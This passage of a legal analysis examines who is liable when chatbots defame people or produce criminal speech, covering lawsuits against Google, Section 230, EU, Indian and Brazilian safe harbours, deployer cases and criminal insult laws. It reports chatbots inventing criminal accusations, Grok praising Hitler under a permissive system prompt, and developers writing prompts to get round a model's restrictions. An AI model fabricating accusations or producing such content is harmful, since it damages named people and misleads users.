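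A federal court in Illinois took a similar approach. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, sued Google, alleging that in May 2025 its AI Overviews falsely described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Google argued in January 2026 that, given the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe that an overview conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact.

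Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. He says he complained to Google several times from May 2025, that Google privately apologised for an "unknown error", and that false overviews were still appearing in September 2026. He is a limited public figure, meaning someone well known in connection with a particular subject, so he too must prove actual malice. His account of new errors after his complaints may therefore matter more than the wording of any notice.

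Volokh has argued that a statement can defame even if readers know there is a considerable risk of error. Reason's *Large Libel Models*, which collects his posts on the subject, quotes a warning that fabrications can become more dangerous as models become more accurate, because users learn to trust them. He seems right that such a statement can still have a defamatory meaning. A disclaimer that some answers are wrong doesn't tell an employer whether the accusation against a job applicant is one of them, and a cautious employer may reject the applicant anyway. Although a disclaimer is a poor answer to a complaint that a particular sentence is false, it may have more effect on fault, as evidence that the company did not pretend its model was reliable.

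### A solar company with cancelled contracts

All three of these claimants have to meet the standard for public figures, so they are not typical of the people a chatbot might harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an overview that falsely said the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says that Google cited several sources for the claim, none of which contained it.

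Wolf River can also point to customers who left. One cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 because of what Google had displayed, even though Wolf River's chief executive assured the customer that it was false. Wolf River put its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers the case considerably stronger than some earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of real losses. If the court agrees that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company can win by proving negligence.

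So far the parties have fought over which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court in June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan found in January 2026 that Google had missed a 30-day deadline and sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts. The state courts do not appear to have ruled on the defamation claim.

A defamation claim can rest on an exaggeration of real events. Sergii Grybniak has sued Google and X, alleging that their AI tools overstated a real case against him. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A court found against him on registration, and he settled the case without admitting the allegations. The chatbots reportedly told users that a federal court had also found fraud. The Volokh Conspiracy, which counts these as the eighth and ninth such claims in US courts, notes that people often sue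 newspapers over the same kind of exaggeration. Such a case may be easier to judge because the court can compare the chatbot's answer with the published documents.

In February 2026, the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote in *Defamation in the AI Era* that early results favoured developers. Since then, Starbuck and Keene have both survived motions to dismiss, though neither has yet had to prove their case.

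### Is a false answer a product defect?

Some lawyers would prefer to treat a harmful model as a defective product. They can point to a lawsuit against Character.AI, which offers chatbots that play characters, although that case concerns harm to a teenager rather than damage to a reputation. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let claims against the company, its founders and Google go ahead. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement from the claimant's side, describes the central question as whether the underlying language model is a defective product.

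A design-defect claim typically asks whether the company could have built a safer product at reasonable cost. In a defamation case, a court might ask why the software didn't compare an accusation with the page it cited, or why it had no filter to stop the chatbot from repeating an accusation after a complaint. The claimant would not have to find out what any particular employee knew. This approach is attractive because the company makes many of the decisions that affect a chatbot's accuracy long before anyone types the victim's name.

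The constitutional objection is serious because actual malice is a First Amendment rule, and the Supreme Court has already refused to let a public figure avoid it by bringing a different kind of claim. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the Court held that a preacher who sued a magazine for emotional distress over a parody had to prove actual malice too. Another difficulty is practical. Every current model sometimes gets facts wrong, so a court would have to decide how much error makes one defective.

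Private claimants may not need a new standard, since negligence already lets a court ask what precautions a reasonable company would have taken. Wolf River could argue, without calling Google's overview a product, that Google should have checked it against the cited pages. A new standard would matter most to public figures whom a chatbot defames before anyone has complained, but the First Amendment objection is also strongest in their cases. For now, it is probably better for courts to use evidence about a chatbot's design to decide what counts as negligence.

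Litigation under existing law is still expensive. Fuller (2026) points out in *Defamation by AI* that disputes about fault often require costly discovery, so even a successful defence can be a financial burden. Claimants face the same burden, and few private individuals can afford to investigate how Google trains and corrects its models.

The Harvard tort scholar John Goldberg agrees with Volokh that companies offering large language models are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms. But in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, he says the prospects for liability are in some ways "less grim" than Volokh supposes. That exposure depends partly on Section 230, the American safe harbour for other people's content, which Google did not invoke in its motion against Starbuck.

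### England, Canada and Australia

Claimants in other common-law countries have to prove less about fault. Canada and Australia follow the English rule that the defendant has to prove truth, and in all three countries even a politician doesn't have to prove actual malice. England and most of Australia have added a requirement that the claimant prove serious harm, which excludes minor claims.

England's threshold comes from the Defamation Act 2013, which also requires a business to show serious financial loss. Inforrm applies the test to the facts of *Walters* and concludes that Walters would probably struggle in London too, because an accusation does little damage to a reputation when its only reader rejects it. The test is also harder for other claimants because a chatbot's answers vary, so they may be unable to show how many people read the damaging version. Wolf River's cancelled contracts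 are the sort of evidence an English court would want.

English courts have not yet decided who is legally the publisher of a chatbot's statement. In 2009 the High Court ruled that Google was not the publisher of the short extracts in its search results, because software had produced them without human input. An AI company could make the same argument about a chatbot's output. But those extracts reproduced words from other people's websites, and applying the ruling to an accusation that appears on no website would be odd.

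Canada has no general threshold of serious harm. Claimants must show that the words were defamatory, referred to them and reached at least one other person, and the law then presumes falsity and damage. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac also had evidence of actual damage. He learned in December 2025 that an AI Overview had falsely described him as a sex offender, after a First Nation in Nova Scotia confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. Narcity's *Ashley MacIsaac files civil lawsuit against Google* reports that the First Nation later apologised to him publicly. He sued Google in Ontario in February 2026 for $1.5 million but discontinued the case on 29 July, according to 105.9 The Region (2026). The case could have been a useful test of Canadian law, but it ended without a ruling.

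The earliest well-known dispute arose in Australia in 2023, when Brian Hood, the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, discovered that ChatGPT's answers included the false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Hood had reported the bribery, which took place at a subsidiary of Australia's central bank. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI that March and threatened to sue if it did not correct the error within 28 days. Most Australian states require a written notice of this kind before a defamation suit.

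Hood would not have had to prove that ChatGPT's claim about him was false or that anyone at OpenAI knew it was. He would have needed evidence that the claim had reached other people and had caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm. Saying that a mayor was sentenced to prison for bribery is a grave accusation, but a court might still have asked how many people had received it. Hood never brought the case. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its reply when it was about to write his name. This stops the false story but also prevents the chatbot from telling anyone that he was the whistleblower.

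A complaint can sometimes get an error corrected quickly. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes a newspaper illustrator whose name appeared beside a story about the killing of a child. Google's AI summaries then identified the illustrator as the alleged murderer. Google soon corrected the error, but the correction may not have reached people who had already read the summary.

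## Can the company rely on platform safe harbours, or point to the user or the deployer?

If a safe harbour covered its chatbot's answers, Google could end a case like Starbuck's before anyone asked what its employees knew. To qualify, an AI company has to show that someone else supplied the false statement.

### Section 230 in the United States

Section 230 forbids courts to treat a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher of information from "another information content provider". It defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, includes many cases in which courts apply this definition. The words "in part" are bad for AI companies because they allow two parties to be responsible for the same sentence,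 so a company that helped to create it cannot gain Section 230's protection by showing that the user helped too.

A company could argue that it contributed nothing of its own to the output. Jess Miers, a lawyer at the trade group Chamber of Progress, argued in an article described in GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI* that the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide". This is hard to accept for an ordinary question. Someone who asks about a businessman supplies only a name, and the claim that he was convicted of bribery comes from the model. If two people type the same question and only one is told that he was convicted, the question cannot fully explain the accusation.

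Companies might instead argue that the model only remixes other people's words from its training data. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* rejects this argument where the false claim existed nowhere before the chatbot produced it. It also repeats Volokh's reply that people speak by rearranging words they have met before, and can still commit defamation. In July 2025, a federal court in California similarly treated the data company LiveRamp as the content provider of the profiles it had compiled from people's online and offline activities.

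The company has a stronger defence when the model adds less to its sources. In October 2025 an Illinois court applied Section 230 to ordinary search results, because Google had not written the articles it listed. An AI answer that quotes such an article word for word is close to a search result. A faithful paraphrase of a false article is harder to classify, since the accusation comes from the article and the wording from the model. American courts often ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and a paraphrase that adds nothing to the accusation arguably makes no such contribution. Google might therefore win in California on the paraphrased customer complaints for which the Munich court held it responsible.

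No American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's defamatory answer. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's overview, calls whether it applies to generated output an issue of first impression. Legal experts told Fortune (2025) that protection was unclear and in some cases unlikely. Adams did not rule on the question in *Starbuck* because Google did not invoke Section 230.

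The closest ruling, *Bouck v. Meta*, concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. People who had lost money on a Chinese penny stock sued Meta, saying that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. Meta replied that its tools were neutral and that the scammers had supplied everything unlawful. In March 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to apply Section 230 at that stage. He distinguished between structuring information that users provide, which the law protects, and creating information, according to *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026). He accepted that the tool would not have produced its text without "the inspiration from the scammers", but still considered the text Meta's creation.

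That answers Miers's argument fairly directly, since the scammers had given the tool much more input than most people give a chatbot. On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose claimants complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' advertisements. Section 230 protected Meta in that case because the scammers alone had written the content. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), also on Goldman's blog, suggests that *Bouck* could be read to mean that Section 230 covers text a model copies from its index or from the user, but not new text the model generates.

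*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though, because Seeborg only assumed that the claimants' account was true, and in June he dismissed their case on other grounds. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the advertisements, the suit was about Meta's own false statements in connection with securities, and a federal statute bars state-law suits over such statements. Another judge dismissed two similar cases on that ground in July. Someone suing for defamation does not face this problem, because proof that Google composed the accusation defeats the safe harbour and also helps to show that Google published it.

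Congress could settle whether Section 230 immunity covers generative AI. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act of 2023, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would deny immunity for claims based on generative AI (Benton Institute, *Sens. Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers*). A later bill from Hawley and Senator Richard Durbin would apply product liability law to AI (Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). Neither bill appears to have become law. A witness before the Senate Commerce Committee argued that Section 230 already excludes the output of Claude or ChatGPT, because that output is not the content of "another". The witness still wanted Congress to act before lower courts decided otherwise, since they had read the statute broadly in the 1990s. That reading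 is the better one when a chatbot invents a claim, but it needs more argument when the chatbot faithfully summarises someone else's content.

### The European Union's three exemptions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) classifies services by what they do with information that users supply. Article 4 covers a "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, which must not start the transmission, choose the recipient, or select or change the information. A chatbot fails the last condition with every answer because it selects the words.

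Article 5 covers caching, which means storing information automatically and temporarily so that it can be passed on faster. The service must leave the information unchanged and remove its copy once it learns that the original is gone or that an authority has ordered its removal. A search company's stored copy of a web page might qualify. A model's weights are a poor fit because they don't hold a copy that the company could compare with the original and delete.

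Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what it stores at a user's request as long as it does not know that the material is illegal, or acts promptly once it does. For damages claims, a host also loses this protection if it knew of facts that made the illegality apparent. A chatbot company hosts the documents that people upload and the questions they type. Its own replies may be stored on the same server, but no user provided them.

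The exemptions also require neutrality. In *Google France* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice asked whether a service's role was merely technical, automatic and passive, without knowledge of or control over what it stored. Recital 18 of the DSA, which explains the exemptions, excludes information that the service itself provides. Automatic processing can make a service neutral towards a user's text, but text that an AI company's service provides doesn't become the user's just because the software runs automatically and no employee knows what it writes.

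The Munich court refused Google the host exemption on similar grounds, and the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on a generated answer. On appeal, Google could cite the Berlin court's view that users see an AI overview as a new form of search result. It would still have to show that a search engine falls under one of the three articles, which the DSA leaves courts to decide case by case. A win would also protect Google less than a win under Section 230, because all three articles allow courts to order a service to stop an infringement.

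Private individuals may be able to avoid the question of whether a safe harbour applies by relying on the GDPR. In December 2025 the Court of Justice held in *Russmedia*, a case about an online advertising site, that the older version of the host exemption did not excuse the site from its GDPR duties.

Abiri argues that the DSA suits chatbots better than the EU's AI Act does, because legislators designed the DSA for media platforms. He may be right about the duties it places on large services, but its exemptions from liability depend on who supplied the information.

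### India and Brazil

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary, a service that receives, stores or transmits records on behalf of someone else, from liability for "third party information". To qualify, the service must either only provide access to a communication system, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing the receiver, or selecting or modifying the information. It must also follow the government's due diligence rules. The Supreme Court decided in *Shreya Singhal* (2015) that a service loses protection for leaving content up only if it ignores a court order or a government notice, so a complaint from the victim isn't enough.

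A company could cite a 2016 ruling in which the Delhi High Court held that MySpace had not modified users' music merely by using software that automatically changed its format. The comparison is limited because MySpace's users had uploaded the songs, whereas a chatbot's user has not uploaded the accusation that appears in the chatbot's answer.

In February 2026 the Indian government amended its rules to cover "synthetically generated information". Services that let people create such material must label it and try to prevent unlawful uses, and the deadline for obeying most removal orders fell from 36 hours to three. The definition covers realistic audio, images and video, but not a chatbot's written answers. The amendment might still help AI companies, because it places these duties on "intermediaries" that offer generating tools, and a company could argue that the government therefore regards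 it as an intermediary. But ministers cannot widen Section 79 by issuing rules under it, and a company can be an intermediary for its users' uploads without being one for the text its chatbot generates.

Under Article 19 of Brazil's 2014 internet law, the Marco Civil, a platform was normally liable for a user's post only if it disobeyed a court order to remove it. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Federal Court held this partly unconstitutional. For most unlawful content, a platform now risks liability if it ignores a notice from the person affected. It also has to guard against systemic failures involving certain grave crimes, including racism and incitement to suicide.

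The court kept the old rule for offences against honour, which include defamation, so platforms may still wait for a court order before removing a user's defamatory post. An AI company would benefit greatly in Brazil if its chatbot's accusation counted as someone else's content. But Article 19 covers content generated by third parties, so a company that composes the accusation would have to identify a third party who generated it.

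The 2025 ruling mentions chatbots and robots as examples of artificial distribution networks. It presumes that platforms are liable for unlawful content in these networks and in paid advertisements. The judges seem to have meant automated accounts that spread posts. A private answer from ChatGPT to one person is hardly a distribution network, though a lawyer could try to apply the presumption to it.

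| Country | Condition for protection | Does generated text qualify? | How settled is this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Someone else supplied the information; a complaint makes no difference | Unlikely if the model added the falsehood, possible if it quoted a source | Open; one trial court ruled against protection for AI advertising text |
| European Union | A user supplied the information and the service is neutral; a host must act once it knows | Unlikely | Munich refused protection; no ruling from the Court of Justice |
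| India | A third party supplied the information; due diligence and obedience to official orders | Unlikely, though the 2026 rules give companies an argument | Open; apparently no ruling on a chatbot's answer |
| Brazil | A third party generated the content; for defamation, obedience to a court order | Unlikely | Open; the 2025 ruling concerned users' posts |

### The person who asked, and the person who reposted

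Without a safe harbour, the company may still argue that the user is responsible. This is reasonable when the user wrote most of the content. Someone who writes a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the spelling is the author of the accusation in the ordinary sense. Miers told Reason that it is hard to justify liability for a company with reasonable safeguards if "the user deliberately circumvents them". Goldman has suggested that the law might come to treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", a status with no clear precedent.

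In a private chat, provocation may matter less than it seems, because a user who tricks a chatbot into calling the businessman a criminal is normally the only reader and doesn't believe the accusation. The businessman has lost little until the user shows it to other people, and then the user has published it. The company's best argument at that point is that the user chose both to produce the accusation and to spread it. That argument fails if the user asked an innocent question and believed the answer.

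Section 230 protects users as well as companies. It normally protects an American who shares someone else's post unchanged, but it doesn't cover words they add. Two Missouri state senators reposted a false claim that an illegal immigrant had carried out the shooting at the Kansas City Chiefs' victory parade, and each added a comment about the border. The man in the accompanying photograph had no connection with the shooting. In October 2025 a federal court let the legal claims against both senators continue because of what they had added. According to Goldman's blog, Section 230 did not cover the additions, but it is doubtful that one of them, a call to close the border, was false or misleading. A Texas appeal court also refused early protection to a man who had republished a news report under his own headline after learning that the report contained mistakes.

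If the AI company counts as the content provider, a stranger who shares a screenshot of a chatbot's accusation is passing on information from "another" and may be protected. The user who prompted the accusation with a leading question may have helped to create it and could lose that protection. In England, by contrast, anyone who repeats an accusation generally has to prove that it is true, and it is no defence that ChatGPT said it. German law also covers people who spread a false claim they did not invent.

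### A chatbot that posts in public

When a user provokes Grok on X, its reply is published almost immediately. X could claim that it only hosts the reply. That is an ordinary defence for a host when a user posts a screenshot of a ChatGPT answer, because neither X nor its software wrote the text.

The defence is weaker for Grok's own posts. X and xAI have belonged to the same corporate group since March 2025, and Article 6 of the DSA does not protect a host if whoever supplied the content acts under the host's authority or control. In the United States, X might argue that xAI is a separate company and therefore "another" content provider. A court would have to decide whether to treat the companies as separate even though X had built the chatbot into its own service. The victim could avoid this dispute by suing xAI, as the German association did in the Hamburg case.

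Several pending cases about images could produce the first American ruling on Grok and Section 230. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March 2026, alleging that Grok had turned their photographs into sexual images. Miller (2026) writes in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors* that the suit could test the limits of the safe harbour. A judge has refused to pause a separate class action by women over similar images or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Users supplied the photographs in cases of this kind, so xAI has a better argument for blaming them than it would if Grok had invented a criminal conviction.

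### A beauty clinic and an airline

A deployer often knows little about how the model on its website works. In a judgment of 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany considered whether this excuses the deployer (case 4 UKl 3/25, reported in HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray*).

Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, had a chatbot on its website to answer questions and book appointments. On 3 April 2025 someone asked whether its two managing directors, doctors who appear in public as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said yes and offered an appointment. In two further replies, it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Neither man had completed any specialist training. A consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent a warning letter, and Aesthetify switched the chatbot off at once. It later added an instruction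 to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter that removed the word from replies. It refused to sign an undertaking or pay the association's costs of 260 euros, so the association sued.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. It said an outside contractor had built the chatbot using only the company's own web pages, which contained no false statements about the directors, and that nobody could have foreseen the answers. The court held that the chatbot was a technical means Aesthetify used to communicate with customers. The company had decided to use it and could set limits on its answers. The judges took the quick repair as proof of that control. They compared the chatbot with a program that assembles contracts from a customer's answers, which the Federal Court of Justice had already treated as the conduct of the company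 behind it.

The rules on liability for other people's wrongdoing did not apply because the chatbot was not a third party. The court added that Aesthetify would have lost under those rules too, because patients considering cosmetic surgery would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could have added the filter before launch. The company was also responsible for its contractor. The judges left open whether the result would be the same if a user had provoked a false answer with a slanted question.

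DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the court as holding the two doctors responsible, but the order is against their company, and the directors face detention only if the company breaks it. The judgment is not final. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) still listed the judgment as open to appeal in June.

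The case was about misleading advertising, and a clinic can be expected to check what its chatbot tells customers about its staff. It could hardly prepare for a question about a Turkish businessman in Munich. That difference would matter if a court asked what the clinic should have foreseen, but it would not affect the main reasoning, which is that the clinic chose to speak to the public through the chatbot and could change the replies.

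Air Canada tried a similar defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The chatbot linked to another page of the website, which said the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of it more than another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

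Air Canada's suggestion had little chance. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reports that wherever the law has ruled on the matter, it has classified AI systems as objects. An object cannot be a defendant or pay damages, so courts trace the harm it causes to a person or company. California has put part of this into statute with AB 316, which bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation, foreseeability and its share of the fault.

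The Aesthetify and Moffatt cases don't quite support the possible trend DLA Piper sees towards strict liability (liability without fault) for what a company's chatbot says on its own website. German law allows an injunction without fault, and Aesthetify paid no damages beyond the cost of the warning letter. Moffatt won damages because the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care.

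American deployers have an argument that these two companies lacked. A shop that uses OpenAI's model can say that OpenAI is "another information content provider" and that Section 230 therefore protects the shop. This argument fits the statute's text better than a claim by OpenAI that Section 230 protects OpenAI itself. The shop's argument is weaker if it wrote the system prompt or supplied the documents behind the answer, because it may have helped to develop the content "in part". The victim could still sue OpenAI, but would have to find out which company's model the shop used.

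### Models that anyone can download

A developer that offers its model only through its own website can add a filter for all users after a complaint. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, so that anyone can download them and run a copy. Those developers can release a corrected version, but they can't make anyone install it.

Google's Gemma is such a model, and Starbuck's complaint covers it alongside Gemini. In November 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where developers try out models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that the model had invented an accusation of sexual misconduct against her. People who had already downloaded Gemma could keep using it.

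Suppose a company in Vienna downloads a model and runs it on its own website, where it produces the false claim of a conviction. The company chose the model, shows the answer to the reader and can add a filter, so on the Hamm court's reasoning the company is the obvious defendant. The developer never transmitted the sentence and may not know that the website exists. German law can also make someone liable for contributing to another's wrongdoing, but only for what they could reasonably have prevented. A developer may have no reasonable way to prevent what a copy on someone else's computer produces.

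The developer still made the choices that caused the model to invent things, and the businessman could argue in a negligence claim that it should have tested the model better before release. He would struggle to show that better testing would have caught this accusation, particularly if somebody had retrained the model since. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but it won't help him because it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for a damaged reputation. If the website's owner is anonymous or has no money, the businessman may have a valid claim but be unable to recover any compensation.

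### Who pays under the contract

AI companies try to pass these risks on by contract. OpenAI's terms of use have made users responsible for their "content", which includes both their questions and the chatbot's replies. The terms have also required business customers to cover OpenAI's losses if an outsider sues over their use of the service. Such contracts also commonly cap what the AI company has to pay. Some developers promise to defend business customers against certain claims, but these promises usually cover copyright, not defamation.

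The businessman in Munich did not agree to these terms, and a contract binds only its parties, so a clause that says the user is responsible for the output cannot take away his claim against OpenAI. He can sue whichever company the law holds responsible. If he wins against OpenAI, it can then seek the money from the deployer under their contract, but it bears the loss if the deployer is bankrupt.

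A person defamed by a chatbot can't rely on the company's terms of service either. The claimants in *Bouck* argued that Meta had broken its own terms, which prohibit fraudulent advertisements. Seeborg read that ban as a duty on users and found that Meta had never promised to take concrete steps to enforce it. An AI company that forbids its users to generate defamation has similarly made no promise to the people they might defame.

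Contract terms matter more when the victim also has an account. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexual images of her that Grok generated. xAI then sued her in Texas, saying that she had accepted terms of service requiring her to sue there, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. Such a clause determines only where the case is heard, but a distant court can make a claim too expensive to pursue.

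Companies also have to show that the user agreed to the terms. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California refused to apply the same kind of clause against a Grok user because the sign-up and chat screens had not displayed the terms conspicuously enough. Someone who has never opened Grok has an even simpler argument, because they never had a chance to agree.

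## Who commits the offence when a chatbot insults a president or denies the Holocaust?

Companies can agree by contract which of them pays damages, but not who goes to prison. To get a conviction, a prosecutor must identify a person, or in some countries a company, that did something forbidden with the state of mind the offence requires. The Munich court could forbid Google to repeat a false claim without finding anyone at fault, but a criminal court has to find fault, proved to a higher standard than civil courts usually demand.

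In other ways the state has an easier task than a private claimant. French prosecutors can pursue Holocaust denial without a complaint from a survivor, and anyone in Thailand can report an insult to the king. Turkish prosecutors need the justice minister's permission to prosecute someone for insulting the president, but they don't need a complaint from the president. German prosecutors normally need a request from the person insulted, but they can act without one if that person is a politician and they see a special public interest in prosecuting.

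Truth is also a weaker defence. Thai courts do not accept it in royal insult cases, and in Germany even a true statement can be an insult if its form or the occasion makes it abusive. In a Holocaust denial case, the court treats the genocide as an established fact and won't let the defendant dispute it.

### Nine offences in four countries

| Law | What it forbids | Penalty for a person | Must the statement be public? |
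|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, Criminal Code, Article 299 | Insulting the president | 1 to 4 years in prison, a sixth more if public | No |
| Turkey, Law 5816 | Insulting the memory of Atatürk, the republic's founder | 1 to 3 years, half as much again if through the press or in a public place | Yes |
| Turkey, Criminal Code, Article 216(3) | Degrading the religious values of part of the population in a way likely to disturb the peace | 6 months to 1 year | Yes |
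| Germany, Criminal Code, Section 185 | Insulting anyone | A fine or up to 1 year, 2 if public | No |
| Germany, Section 188 | Insulting a politician because of their position, in a way that could seriously hamper their public work | A fine or up to 3 years | Yes, or the speaker must distribute it |
| Germany, Section 130(1) | Inciting hatred against a national, racial, religious or ethnic group | 3 months to 5 years | No, but it must be capable of disturbing the peace |
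| Germany, Section 130(3) | Approving, denying or playing down the Nazi genocide in a way capable of disturbing the peace | A fine or up to 5 years | Yes, or at a meeting |
| France, Press Law of 1881, Article 24 bis | Disputing crimes against humanity as the Nuremberg tribunal's statute defined them | Up to 1 year and a fine of 45,000 euros | Yes |
| Thailand, Criminal Code, Section 112 | Defaming, insulting or threatening the king, queen, heir or regent | 3 to 15 years | No |

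All nine offences require intent, because each country's criminal code makes intent the general rule and none of these provisions extends to carelessness. Speakers normally meet this requirement if they understand what the words mean and choose to communicate them, even if they don't want to hurt anyone.

The last column separates private chatbots from those that post on a social network. If ChatGPT denies the Holocaust to one user in Lyon, the answer is probably not a public statement under French law until somebody shares it, whereas a reply from Grok on X is public immediately. Insulting a president or a king can be an offence even in private, but a prosecutor would first have to learn of the conversation.

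Thai courts can impose a separate sentence for each post. In January 2024 an appeal court raised Mongkol Thirakot's total sentence to 50 years for posts on Facebook. Thai police have also acted against someone who denied writing the words. In April 2025 they arrested the American political scientist Paul Chambers over a webinar advertisement on the website of a research institute in Singapore. Prosecutors dropped the case the next month, after Chambers said he had neither written nor published the text.

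### What human rights law allows

The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Turkey, Germany and France, treats insults to presidents very differently from Holocaust denial. In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021), a man had spent about two months in pre-trial detention and received a suspended sentence of 11 months and 20 days for sharing two Facebook posts, one of them a caricature of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who was drawn in women's clothes. The Court found that Turkey had violated his freedom of expression. It held that a state cannot justify using a separate insult law to give its head of state special protection against criticism, and told Turkey to bring Article 299 into line with the European Convention on Human Rights.

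Turkey has kept prosecuting people under Article 299, including Esila Ayık and Timothy Ash. The Court's reasoning also casts some doubt on Germany's Section 90, which punishes publicly disparaging the federal president with three months to five years in prison. The president must authorise any prosecution. France abolished its offence of insulting the president in 2013, after losing a similar case in Strasbourg.

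The European Court of Human Rights gives Holocaust denial almost no protection. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), it rejected a convicted author's complaint because the European Convention on Human Rights does not protect people who use its freedoms to attack its basic values. Someone convicted in Paris over a chatbot's denial of the gas chambers would therefore have to argue about who was responsible for the words, whereas someone convicted in Ankara over a chatbot's insult to the president would have a good argument that the words themselves were protected.

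In the United States, the First Amendment protects insults to a president and Holocaust denial unless they fall into a narrow category such as incitement or threats. Outside those categories, a prosecutor would have no offence to charge, so the question of a chatbot's intent would not arise. For threats, the Supreme Court held in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) that the state must prove the speaker was at least reckless about how others would understand the words.

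### An insult that nobody meant

The chatbot discussed earlier called Turkey's president a crude name when someone in Vienna asked about a businessman. In law, the model has no intent, and perhaps neither the engineers nor the user wanted an insult. The offence is even harder to apply under the German courts' definition of an insult as an expression of one's own disrespect, because the people at the company may have no opinion of the president.

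A prosecutor could try a weaker form of intent. In Germany and Turkey, a person who foresees that an offence may result and accepts it can be acting intentionally, though Turkish law then reduces the sentence. Every operator knows that its chatbot will sooner or later insult somebody, but knowing of this general risk is not the same as accepting a particular offence. An operator that trains its model to avoid abuse and filters the replies has good evidence that it did not accept the offence. Mark Walters lost a similar argument, which relied on OpenAI's general knowledge that its chatbot made errors.

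The operator's own instructions could change that, because an instruction to be provocative is some evidence of what the company was willing to accept. In July 2025 xAI instructed Grok in its system prompt not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. That month a user asked Grok which historical figure would best deal with "anti-white hate", and Grok named Adolf Hitler "without hesitation", according to *Contestation de crime contre l'humanité et négationnisme sur le réseau social X* (2025), a statement by the French human rights and anti-racism groups LDH and SOS Racisme. xAI then removed the instruction. The condition about substantiation would help the defence, because no one can substantiate praise for Hitler or denial of the gas chambers.

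In September 2025 a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind Alien Chat, an app offering AI companions, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. The court found they had written system prompts to get round the underlying model's restrictions. They appealed. The case concerned sexual text and a legal system with far fewer protections for speech, but European lawyers would recognise the reasoning. The developers didn't write the individual replies, but they deliberately built a service to produce that kind of reply.

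### The user as author

If a user dictates an insult, has a chatbot polish it and posts the result, a prosecutor can show the user's intent without any theory about AI. The operator's records of the user's questions may even be unusually good evidence, because they can show exactly what the user wanted.

As of early December 2026, there appears to have been no public report of a user being prosecuted because a chatbot insulted a head of state or denied the Holocaust. An early and widely reported arrest over generated text involved a different offence. In May 2023, police in Gansu, China, detained a man surnamed Hong on suspicion of spreading false news after he used ChatGPT to write false reports of a fatal train crash and published them through many accounts.

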